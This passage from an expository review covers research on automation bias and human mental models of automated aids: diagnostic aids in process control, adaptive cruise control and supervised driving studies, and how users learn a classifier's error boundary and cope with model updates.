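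Three of the people with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much too low. The aid's diagnosis implied a normal flow, so they may have seen what they expected to see, or they may have forgotten the reading and inferred it from the diagnosis they had just accepted. Manzey and colleagues favour inattention as the explanation and call the effect "looking but not seeing". In either case, a supervisor reviewing the record of clicks would have concluded that these operators had checked the aid perfectly.

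The numbers are small, and the participants were students who had known the plant for a few days. But the comparison with the unaided group is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that an operator has to know both the plant and that the aid can be wrong. These students knew enough about the plant to diagnose the fault, but they seem not to have had in mind that the aid might be wrong when they needed to.

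### Being told that the aid can fail

The researchers had told everyone who used the aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect. In 2006 and 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had asked whether people need to experience a failure before such a warning affects what they do. Some participants saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. In the 2008 experiment, 21% of all participants later followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of these had not checked it fully.

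Participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training opened no more readings than the others between faults, while the aid was silent. They had apparently learned that its diagnoses could be wrong, but had not applied this to its alarms.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, reversed the test and analysed results from 23 engineering students. During training, the aid gave one group no alarm for two of ten faults. An experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had caught, so that nobody could overlook the aid's failures. The other group trained with an aid that worked perfectly and received only the warning. Both groups then used the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

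| | Only warned | Met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% overall, no difference between groups | |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 74% overall, almost equally divided | |

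Practice greatly helped people with the kind of failure they had practised. It had no measurable effect on the other kind, even though everyone in both groups had also experienced two missed alarms in the hour or so before the wrong diagnosis. With about a dozen people in each group, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but the figures show no sign of one.

The participants' behaviour is defensible, because a program can be bad at noticing faults and good at naming the ones it notices. Muir and Moray had found earlier that distrust of one function spreads to others, but Bahner and colleagues took their own result as a sign that operators can distinguish between the functions of one device. Operators therefore need to experience a failure of each main function during training. Trainees who are shown only one will probably not generalise from it to the others.

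The results in the second row fell quickly, from 80% to 22%. The group that had only been warned seems to have learned about as much from a single missed alarm during the test as the other group had learned in training. The advantage of demonstrating a failure in training is that nothing real is at stake when the operator misses it.

### How long the lesson lasts

The second 2012 experiment examined the timing of failures. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave every student either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by the wrong one that the researchers used as the test.

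| Correct diagnoses before the test | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The difference was statistically significant, but there were only 11 errors in the whole experiment, and it would not have been significant if two or three people had decided differently.

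In the groups that worked with the aid for longer, an early failure reduced trust abruptly, and trust recovered slowly over the next twenty correct diagnoses. Students who had seen the early failure completed 97.4% of the necessary checks over the session, compared with 92.0% for the others. This gap did not close as their trust returned, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed it. The failure may have made thorough checking a habit that no longer depended on how suspicious the students felt.

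The length of the aid's good record made no significant difference. This is a little surprising, because Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, attribute over-reliance partly to long periods of reliable automation. Twenty correct diagnoses in a couple of hours may be too few to show the effect. Operators in real plants can go months or years without seeing an aid fail, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory session is a poor substitute for that experience.

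An earlier review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), was bleaker. It concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The later results are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since two students followed a wrong diagnosis even after seeing the aid give one before. But the results also suggest that the review was too pessimistic about reducing the bias. Instructions alone do look weak, because every participant who followed a wrong diagnosis had been warned that the aid made mistakes.

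Nobody has separated the possible reasons why experience works better. Experiencing a failure may change how likely the operator thinks another one is. It may also give the operator practice in recognising when the aid contradicts the readings, which a warning does not. The second reason would explain why practice with missed alarms did not help with wrong diagnoses, since the two look nothing alike on the screen.

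### What plant operators know about failure

A person could have an excellent understanding of how a plant works and know little about how it goes wrong. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies expert decision-making, and Ron Besuijen ran into this distinction in a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators, the people who run a plant from its control room. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* summarises the outcome. The researchers had started by defining a mental model as someone's understanding of how something works, and what they found made them widen the definition to four parts:

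1. how the system works;
2. how the system fails;
3. workarounds;
4. confusions.

In AutoCAMS, knowing how gas flows from the tanks to the cabin belongs to the first part, and knowing what a leaking valve does to the readings belongs to the second. A workaround is a way to keep going despite the failure, such as holding the oxygen level steady by hand. The confusions would include the pairs of faults that look identical until the operator adjusts something.

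The same four parts apply to the students' models of the aid, which were much less complete. The students knew what the aid was for, that it could fail, and that they could work around a failure by diagnosing the fault themselves. But nobody taught them how the aid arrived at a diagnosis or which faults it was likely to get wrong, and there was nothing to teach, because the researchers had scheduled its mistakes.

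Structural knowledge of the kind taught with the phaser panel covers the first part and some of the second, but it doesn't automatically supply the third. The Lion Air crew who landed safely had no structural model of MCAS, but they found a workaround in the cutout switches. Klein and Besuijen's definition includes that sort of knowledge. However, their study only describes what eight experienced people know, so it cannot show that operators with all four parts catch more errors than operators with one.

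### What counts as an automation failure

Automation can fail in other ways than by suddenly giving a wrong diagnosis after always being right. In a 2024 article, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who study nuclear control rooms, argued that experiments rely too heavily on sudden and unexplained failures, while real accidents are usually messier. They proposed a classification to encourage researchers to test other kinds of failure. Fifteen commentaries followed, and Skraaning and Jamieson revised the classification in response.

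| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation loses a function or gives bad output because of its own logic or hardware | An instrument fault disables one automatic function |
| Systemic failure | The automation works as designed, but with bad data or in a situation it was not designed for | MCAS responding to a faulty sensor |
| Interaction breakdown | The automation hides what it is doing or why | The unexpected modes on Asiana flight 214 |
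| Human or organisational slip | People misunderstand or misuse it, often after poor training or under heavy workload | Someone switches a function off by accident |

The human factors researcher Mica Endsley agreed that the term needed a better definition but disliked this one. She objected that the scheme mixes causes with effects. For instance, an operator's wrong mental model could be classed as a slip if the training was inadequate, or as an interaction breakdown if the automation was too complicated and hid too much. She also saw no evidence that people respond differently to the different kinds, and thought using the last category meant blaming operators for problems that designers and employers had created.

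Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had wanted a list of realistic failures to use in experiments and never intended to trace causes. They pointed out that their original list already attributed most of the slips to things like poor usability and inadequate training, but they reworded parts to avoid misplaced blame. They conceded that evidence about people's responses was missing and said they were running simulator studies to collect it.

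Endsley's example is fair, because the pilots in earlier sections often had both problems at once. The Berlin experiments slightly support the other side. Practice with missed alarms had different effects from practice with wrong diagnoses, so at least some distinctions between failures matter to operators, although these are not the distinctions in the table.

Amy Pritchett, another of the commentators, doubted that the cause of a failure matters much to operators during the failure. Their first job is to return to a stable state, often by disconnecting the automation, and they can investigate later if there is time. The cause matters more in AutoCAMS, where an operator can hold the oxygen steady by hand for as long as necessary but can't fix the fault without the right diagnosis.

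### Whether more automation makes failures worse

The argument over definitions grew out of an older, sharper one about the "lumberjack effect". Christopher Wickens took the name from the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. As automation takes over more of a job, routine performance improves, but people cope worse when the automation fails. Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and others combined the results of more than a dozen experiments and found this pattern. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline as the automation did more, which would explain why they coped worse.

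The first of the 2012 AutoCAMS experiments was designed partly to test this. Each of the 42 students who had the aid used one of three versions, with 14 students per version. One version only named the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

| What the aid did | Mean time to the correct repair order | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
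|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 28.3 s | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions | 28.5 s | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out | 20.9 s | 5 of 14 |

The most automated version was the fastest, as the lumberjack idea predicts, but it did not lead more people into the error. The predicted harm appeared instead in checking, where students with that version were more likely to skip the adjustments needed to check the hardest diagnoses. There were also signs of lost manual skill. When all the students went back to working without the aid, those who had used the most automated version controlled the plant slightly worse than they had at the start, while those who had used the other two controlled it better. Manzey and colleagues called the evidence for this loss weak.

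Other experiments they review also had conflicting results. Pilots who used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft did worse with wrong advice than with no aid, and the effect was stronger when the aid recommended actions as well as naming the problem. In an earlier experiment on a version of AutoCAMS, however, people whose aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when it broke down. The veto gave them a fixed period to check, so the result may have been due more to time pressure than to the amount of automation.

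In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect with eight crews of three experienced nuclear operators in a realistic simulator. An automated aid helped the crews through a checklist at four levels of automation. In each scenario, a valve stayed open when it should have closed. The crews coped no worse at the higher levels, and their awareness of the plant improved on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect might not extend to complex work done by experts.

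Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve had failed, not the automation, which raised the question of what counts as an automation failure. Endsley sided with Jamieson and Skraaning on that question but agreed with most of the other criticisms. Eight crews were too few to detect a difference. After the first stuck valve, the others could hardly have surprised the crews, who also had no competing tasks. Their awareness was measured at the end of each scenario by having them rate the importance of eight plant variables, and by then they might have worked out what had happened.

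Endsley added that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that fail to find it do not refute it. She also cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and classed 58% of them as cases where the crew no longer understood what was happening. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure of awareness has been properly validated for process control, so the same complaint would apply to any study in the field.

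Endsley is right that eight crews are too few to rule out the lumberjack effect. But the accidents she cites do not establish it, because a list of automated flights that went wrong leaves out the failures that crews handled well and does not show how crews with less automation would have managed. The laboratory evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence against it, but how large the effect is among experienced crews in a real control room is still an open question.

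The fifteen commentaries agreed more about the experiments, and none defended the usual practice of surprising participants with simple, arbitrary failures. Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failures from driving experiments into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories and found only two studies that had used a systemic failure. Shayne Loft, who has run many experiments of the usual kind, said that participants in them can learn only how often the automation fails, because the failures come at random. The operators he has observed in aviation and defence learn which situations cause trouble and can predict when they will need to step in. The students in Berlin could not learn this, because they could not have worked out from the plant or the fault which diagnosis would be wrong.

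## Drivers learning the limits of adaptive cruise control

Drivers who use an assistance system have a better chance of predicting its failures than the students in Berlin had with their tool, because the system's limits are fairly regular and the owner's manual lists them. But drivers don't have to pass a test on the manual before using the system. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) cites focus-group research in which drivers had formed their beliefs mainly by using the system.

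On an empty road, adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver has set, like ordinary cruise control. It also measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, usually by radar. If that vehicle is slower than the set speed, ACC brakes and accelerates to keep a gap the driver has chosen. It does not steer, and it will not exceed the set speed to keep up with a faster car.

Several of ACC's limits arise because its radar picks up what is directly in front of the car. ACC may respond late to a merging vehicle and may miss a motorcycle riding near the edge of the lane. On a bend, the radar can point into another lane, so ACC may lose the car it was following or slow down for a truck that the driver is about to pass. Other limits are harder to guess. ACC may not respond to a stopped vehicle or a much slower one, and drivers cannot count on it to react to a traffic cone or a tyre in the road.

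These limits are most dangerous when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle that the radar does not detect. Because ACC then detects nothing in the lane, it accelerates towards the set speed.

### Three descriptions of the same system

In a 2013 study, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems, psychologists at Chemnitz University of Technology, tested how much the first description of ACC matters. They chose 51 people from 396 applicants to form three matched groups. One group read a correct description, which included the situations the system could not handle. Another read an idealised description that left those situations out. The third read an incorrect description that warned of problems the system did not have. Everyone then drove the same motorway route with the same ACC in a simulator three times within six weeks.

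The drivers' beliefs converged on those of the group with the correct description, but trust and acceptance did not converge in the same way. Both rose steadily in the group that had read the correct description. They also rose, from a lower starting point, in the group that had read about non-existent problems. Drivers who had read the idealised description had high trust at first, but their trust fell as they ran into limits the description had left out, and it did not recover.

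So the same failures reduced trust in one group and not in another. When ACC loses a car on a bend, a driver who has read that this can happen sees the description confirmed, while a driver who has not read it discovers that the description was wrong. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* (2014), relates the loss of trust to the effort of revising a mental model. The more a driver had to revise, the lower the trust and acceptance. Beggiato concluded that trial and error without any information is not enough for trust to become stable. Drivers with stable trust are not necessarily safer, though, since a driver whose trust has fallen may well watch the road more carefully.

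With experience, limits that drivers had read about but never encountered also tended to disappear from their mental models. This was an improvement for the group with the incorrect description, because those problems did not exist. But drivers cannot tell a false warning from a true warning about a rare problem, because in both cases they can drive many times without encountering the problem. Javaux's pilots forgot rarely needed conditions in much the same way.

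### Three and a half hours of driving

In a later study on real roads, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had 15 drivers who were new to ACC read the manual and then drive the same route ten times. Learning, trust and acceptance all followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. For example, if a task takes 80% as long on the second attempt as on the first, it will take 64% as long on the fourth and 51% on the eighth, so most of the gain comes early. In the study, learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, by which time the drivers had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours.

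Here too, limits described in the manual faded from drivers' mental models if they did not encounter them, even though the limits were real. If a driver meets a particular limit once every 5,000 km on average, the chance of meeting it in the first 185 km is about 4%, so nearly all drivers would feel they had mastered the system before seeing it fail in that way. A study of fifteen people on one route cannot establish how quickly drivers in general learn, but a few hours of driving covers so much less than several thousand kilometres that the exact learning time hardly matters here.

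Owners have much longer to learn. AAA's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) assessed drivers' understanding six times over six months, then observed them in a simulator in situations that might exceed what ACC could do. It was a project of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity that also co-sponsored the 2020 study. When AAA announced the results (2022), it warned that self-taught drivers might not fully master a system. A small group had become overconfident, wrongly believing that their time spent driving had made them experts.

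Drivers do seem to learn some limits. Other AAA research, covered in AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*, found that people grew more comfortable with assistance systems with use, but were less likely to switch them on in heavy traffic or bad weather. Drivers can see rain or a traffic jam before deciding whether to use ACC, but they get no such warning of a motorcycle hidden behind a van.

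Newer systems steer as well as control speed, so drivers have more to learn. Salehi and colleagues (2025) examined early mental models of one such system, Tesla's Autopilot, which drivers must supervise at all times. Most of the participants' beliefs matched how the system works. The worrying gaps in their understanding concerned its limitations in city driving.

### Strong and weak models in a simulator

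None of this shows that a better mental model makes a driver respond sooner when the system reaches a limit. Dickie and Boyle found in 2009 that drivers who did not know ACC's limits, or were unsure of them, used it more often in hazardous ways, for instance on curvy roads. That finding was about when drivers chose to use ACC, whereas Gaspar and colleagues set out to measure what happened once the system could no longer handle the situation.

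The researchers began by asking 231 people four multiple-choice questions about ACC. Only 11 answered all four correctly, and 80 got one right or none. They assigned high scorers to a "strong" group and low scorers to a "weak" group, and excluded the 91 people who scored two. They then widened the gap by training the groups differently. The strong group saw diagrams and detailed explanations of what ACC could not do, while the weak group saw short lists of how to turn the system on, set the speed and turn it off. During a 20-minute practice drive, a researcher answered questions fully for the strong group and minimally for the weak one.

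A longer test after the practice drive confirmed the difference between the two groups of 39. It included true-or-false statements, questions about the controls, and three drawings of traffic for which drivers had to predict what ACC would do and explain why.

| | Strong group | Weak group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on what ACC does | 94% | 79% |
| Correct on its limits | 92% | 47% |
| Felt that their knowledge had improved | 37 of 39 | 36 of 39 |

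The last row shows that people's own ratings of how well they understand a tool can be misleading. The weak group got more than half of the questions about limits wrong, but learning which lever to press left them feeling almost as well informed as the strong group.

Everyone then drove for about 40 minutes on a simulated highway and met six staged events in the same order. One of these, a fast car merging ahead, required no action. The researchers dropped another, a truck on a curve, because the simulated ACC had behaved inconsistently. Drivers could respond to the remaining four by changing lanes or by deactivating ACC with the brake pedal or a lever.

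| Event | What ACC did | What drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead moved over, revealing a vehicle at 30 mph | Detected it and slowed | 9 strong and 16 weak drivers left ACC on |
| The car ahead moved over, revealing a slow motorcycle | Missed it and accelerated to 70 mph | The strong group deactivated ACC more often; 2 strong and 5 weak drivers collided with the motorcycle |
| The car ahead moved over, revealing a work zone | Did not respond | All but one driver deactivated ACC; nobody collided |
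| The car ahead drifted towards the shoulder | Lost it and accelerated to 70 mph | Both groups deactivated ACC at similar rates; 1 strong driver collided |

Across the last three events, the strong group deactivated ACC sooner and stayed further from the hazard. The difference in distance was statistically significant (p = .04), but the difference in time narrowly missed significance (p = .07). Among drivers who left ACC on and changed lanes instead, the strong group was also somewhat quicker, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Gaspar and colleagues say that model quality "clearly impacted" safety and performance, which slightly overstates these results. There were only eight collisions, so the three-to-five split is very little evidence of a difference between the groups.

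They also found that drivers with higher test scores deactivated ACC sooner in each of these three events. The correlations ranged from -0.31 to -0.36, so knowledge accounted for roughly 10 to 13% of the variation in response time. There was no such relationship in the event ACC handled by itself. This fits the idea that knowledge mattered because it let drivers anticipate when ACC would not help them.

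However, the researchers had not assigned people to the groups at random. Eighteen of the strong group had driven a car with ACC before, compared with three of the weak group. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from practice, or from whatever had led those people to learn about ACC. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of drivers' backgrounds from those of the training.

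The difference between the work zone and the motorcycle is perhaps more informative than the averages. Almost everyone in every group took over at the work zone, since drivers can see that a closed lane calls for action without knowing how radar works. The better-informed drivers were more likely than the others to take over for the motorcycle, which was moving in the same direction and looked much more like the traffic ACC had been handling. Knowing about a limit may be most useful when a situation ACC can't handle looks routine.

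### Hitting an object in plain view

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, staged a similar event with a real car on a Swedish test track. All 106 drivers worked for Volvo Cars, but none developed automated driving. The car steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly while following another car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a filled garbage bag.

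In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received only a brief instruction to supervise, and the car braked for the object by itself. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

The other two experiments tried to correct this. A reminder appeared whenever a driver looked away for too long, and half the drivers in the third experiment also got a reminder if they took their hands off the wheel. The researchers also explained the system's limits. In the second experiment, drivers read a two-page manual. In the third, they attended a 30-minute class, usually some days before the drive, where they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and were given an example of a situation in which they would have to brake or steer around one. This time the car did not brake.

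| Preparation | Object | Hit it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual and attention reminders | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class and attention reminders | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class and attention reminders | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| Class, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |

The reminders got drivers to keep their eyes on the road and, when asked, their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers still hit the object. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos again in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that all but one of the 76 were looking at the road throughout the last two seconds.

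The class may have helped. Every driver whose car did not brake had received at least the manual, so there was no uninformed group to compare them with, and uninformed drivers might have crashed much more often. The setting may also have made drivers less cautious. They knew they were in an experiment, with two test leaders in the car, and some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. But the class was more explicit than anything most car buyers receive, and 16 of the 60 people who had the training still crashed.

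### Knowing a limit and expecting it now

Almost all the drivers who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. One of them, who had received the class, recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this." The driver had been taught that the car does not detect objects on the road, but still needed to recognise that this was one of those objects and predict that the car would not brake in the next three seconds.

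The general fact seems to have been what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge, and the driving experiment suggests why such knowledge might stay unused. The drivers had heard the fact in a sentence from a class the week before, but for half an hour they had watched the car slow down whenever the vehicle ahead did. One driver explained trusting the car by saying that the object was a direct obstacle and that the car had braked for the lead car all along. That was a sensible generalisation from everything the driver had seen, but it was false for stationary objects.

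The timing of the responses partly supports this account. Pipkorn and colleagues asked drivers how much they had trusted the car to handle the object, and compared 46 high-trust drivers with 26 low-trust drivers. The object was briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead, before the lead car hid it again. Both groups first looked surprised at about the same time, between seven and eight seconds before reaching the object. The low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before the object, and the high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group, and about half of the drivers who crashed never began to steer.

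In the terms used for the phaser panel, most of these drivers easily detected the object but were late to detect that the car was not responding to it. Nothing on the road or the dashboard showed this. The only evidence was that the car had not yet braked, but a car that was going to brake would not have done so at once either. In the first experiment, the automatic braking began two seconds before the car would have reached the object. A driver who waited past that point before deciding that the car would not brake would have had less time left than the low-trust drivers typically used.

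The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they look because drivers gave them after the event, when those who had hit the garbage bag had an obvious reason to say they had trusted the car. Among the drivers who avoided the object, those with high trust responded only slightly later than those with low trust. The apparent effect of trust also conflicts with an earlier study, *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), which found that users' mental models affected how they reacted when ACC failed, but that their trust in ACC did not.

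The two results may be compatible, because a driver can trust ACC in general and still know that it will not stop for a parked car. Pipkorn and colleagues asked drivers about their trust in the car to handle this object, which is close to asking what they had expected it to do. On that reading, both studies found that drivers' expectations about the specific situation mattered. With only 26 drivers, the 2015 study could also have missed a modest effect of general trust.

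Drivers other than Volvo's employees also wait for the automation to act. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers took their first relevant action later, and with less time to spare, when the car was steering and controlling its speed than when they drove themselves. When driving manually, most of them acted in anticipation of a hazard, as they had no reason to wait and see whether the car would brake.

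These results are compatible with those of Gaspar and colleagues, whose better-informed drivers kept a safer distance. Those drivers learned the limits minutes before the test and then met several failures within one drive, so they had little chance to forget. The Volvo drivers had longer to forget, and the car drove flawlessly for a long time before the object appeared. Experiencing one kind of failure may also not prepare drivers for another, as in the AutoCAMS experiments. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, and five of the 16 drivers still hit it.

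Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver at all, or make it unmistakable that the driver must share control throughout. Pipkorn and colleagues suggested testing whether a warning just before the event would make drivers respond earlier. A warning might well help, but the car can give one only if it detects the object, and these drivers needed to step in because the car could not detect it.

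## Learning which cases a classifier gets wrong

A manual can list the limits of adaptive cruise control because engineers know what the radar picks up. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, rarely comes with such a list. Developers train it on examples and have to test it to find out which cases it gets wrong. Users often find out by running into its mistakes as they work.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) explains that these users need to learn the classifier's error boundary, the division between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts which patients will have to return to hospital, and a doctor uses its advice to decide whom to place in a costly outpatient programme. Suppose the classifier is right about 85% of patients. If the doctor knows only this figure, she can't tell which recommendations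 to override.

### What makes a boundary easy to learn

In symbols, let h(x) be the classifier's answer for an input x. The error boundary is a function f that gives "true" if the answer is correct and "false" if it is not:

f(x, h(x)) → {true, false}

The operator's mental model is a similar function, m(x′), which predicts whether the answer will be correct. The input is written x′ because the operator may see different facts from the classifier. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient skips her medication, while the classifier has the latest test results. Where m and f disagree, the operator either accepts a wrong answer or overrides a right one.

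A classifier also has a decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different answers. A doctor might know that a classifier flags every patient over 80 without knowing which of those flags are wrong.

Bansal and colleagues studied two properties of the error boundary and one of the task. The first is parsimony, the simplicity of the rule that describes the errors. "Wrong about old patients with high blood pressure" is parsimonious because it is a single conjunction, a set of conditions joined by "and". "Wrong about old patients with high blood pressure, or young patients with low blood pressure" is less parsimonious because it has two.

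Stochasticity is how unreliably the rule separates errors from correct answers. If a classifier is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else, its error boundary is not stochastic. If it is right about 10% of those young patients, the boundary is more stochastic, and a doctor who has learned the rule will sometimes override good advice. A boundary can be stochastic because the outcome is partly unpredictable, because the developers chose a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong, or because the errors depend on something the doctor cannot see. In the last case, two patients can look identical to her even though the classifier is right about only one. Rushby made much the same point about autopilots whose displays hide a change of state.

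Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. Adding features doesn't lengthen a rule such as "wrong about small circles", but it gives the operator more possible rules to eliminate. If each feature has two values, objects with three features allow 12 rules that combine two conditions, and objects with ten features allow 180.

### When accepting the advice pays

Bansal and colleagues tested these properties with an online game about a production line. A worker has to say whether each object that passes by is defective. An AI system called Marvin recommends an answer. The worker can accept it or press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns the worker nothing. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if Marvin is wrong.

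The software decided at random what counted as defective, so nobody could become good at judging the objects. People could earn a high score only by using the feedback after every decision to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

Let p be the probability that Marvin is right about an object. Accepting then earns, on average,

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents,

which is more than zero only if p is above 0.8. For a gain G and a loss L, accepting pays when p is greater than L/(G + L). If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, Marvin would need to be right just over half the time. If it cost 396 cents, Marvin would need to be right more than 99% of the time.

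The best choice depends on the value of p for the particular object, so it helps to know the error boundary. Suppose that, out of 100 objects, Marvin is wrong about the 15 small circles and right about the other 85. A worker who knows only the overall accuracy will accept everything, because 85% is above the threshold, and earn 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents. A worker who knows the boundary will compute the small circles, accept the rest and earn 85 × 4 = 340 cents.

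If Marvin is right about only 75 objects in 100, but a simple rule still describes all 25 errors, the worker who knows only the accuracy should compute everything, which earns nothing. The worker who knows the rule earns 300 cents, three times what the first worker earned with the more accurate Marvin.

### Workers learning Marvin's mistakes

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. They excluded the bottom quarter of performers to remove people who were not really trying. This probably also removed some who had tried and failed to learn the boundary, so the results may make the learning look easier than it was.

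Over the course of the game, the remaining workers' earnings came closer to the best possible. One worker's record shows how uneven this learning could be. Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour. After an early loss, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its advice on small blue ones and lost money on several. She eventually learned to override it on the blue ones too, then made a mistake on another red one. From about round 45 she made far fewer mistakes, presumably because she had realised that colour was irrelevant.

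Bansal and colleagues call her early model over-fitted, because it covered fewer cases than the true rule. A model can also be over-generalised, as when a worker overrides Marvin on all small objects. Over-generalising is the cheaper mistake here, because each unnecessary override forgoes 4 cents, while each wrong answer the worker accepts costs 16. A worker who is unsure of the boundary therefore does better to override too often than too rarely, much as Norman's calculator users pressed CLEAR more times than they needed to.

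Workers scored higher when one conjunction described Marvin's errors than when two did, and scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. But scores rose when Bansal and colleagues added conditions to a single conjunction, which fits the theory less well because a longer rule is less parsimonious by their own definition. They attribute the rise to the errors becoming more specific. Parsimony therefore seems to help mainly when it reduces the number of separate kinds of error to remember, and a long description of one narrow kind may do little harm.

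The stochasticity experiment compared four boundaries. The middle columns of the table show the average value of accepting Marvin's advice, calculated from the payoffs.

| Chance that Marvin is wrong | Value of accepting if the object fits the rule | Value of accepting if it does not | Workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% if the object fits the rule, otherwise 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
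| 85%, otherwise 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 70%, otherwise 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85%, otherwise 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed close to 50% |

In the first three versions, Marvin was always right about objects outside the rule, so every error helped reveal the rule. In the last version, Marvin could be wrong about any object, and workers hardly improved. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such a boundary is hard to learn, but the payoffs may also have contributed to the lack of improvement. For objects outside the rule, even a worker who knew it perfectly gained only a cent on average by accepting, and lost 16 cents about one time in seven, so pressing the button for every object would have cost that worker very little.

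Participants could learn when Marvin would be wrong only because its errors followed a rule that the researchers had written, unlike those of the diagnostic aid in the Berlin experiments. The game also made overriding Marvin easy, because the button always supplied the right answer. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a slightly less accurate classifier can be the better choice for developers if people can predict its mistakes. The arithmetic supports this, but the experiments don't show how often a trained classifier's errors follow a short rule.

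### When an update moves the boundary

Developers retrain classifiers as they collect more data, and each new version may be wrong about different cases. A companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), examines how this affects people who have learned which cases the old version gets wrong. It measures an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right.

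Suppose a worker has learned that Marvin is wrong about small circles, which make up 15 of every 100 objects, and keeps following that rule after an update.

| Version | Accuracy | Marvin's errors | Compatibility | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 15 small circles | | 340 cents |
| Compatible update | 90% | 10 of the small circles | 100% | 340 cents |
| Incompatible update | 90% | 10 red squares | 88% | 140 cents |

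Both updates raise Marvin's accuracy by the same amount. After the compatible update, the worker still overrides Marvin on five small circles that it now gets right, so she does no worse than before. After the incompatible update, she also overrides it unnecessarily on small circles, but she accepts ten wrong answers about red squares, which Marvin used to get right. More experience with the old version would only make her more confident in Marvin's answers about red squares.

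The study found the same effect in people. An update that made the classifier more accurate could make the person and the classifier perform worse together if it conflicted with what the person had learned. MCAS similarly violated an expectation that 737 pilots had learned.

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that ordinary training methods do not produce compatible updates. This is to be expected, because standard training optimizes for accuracy without considering which cases the previous version got right. They propose adding a penalty during retraining for each error on a case that the old version got right. Developers can adjust the size of the penalty to control how much accuracy, if any, they give up for compatibility.

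### Telling people where the errors are

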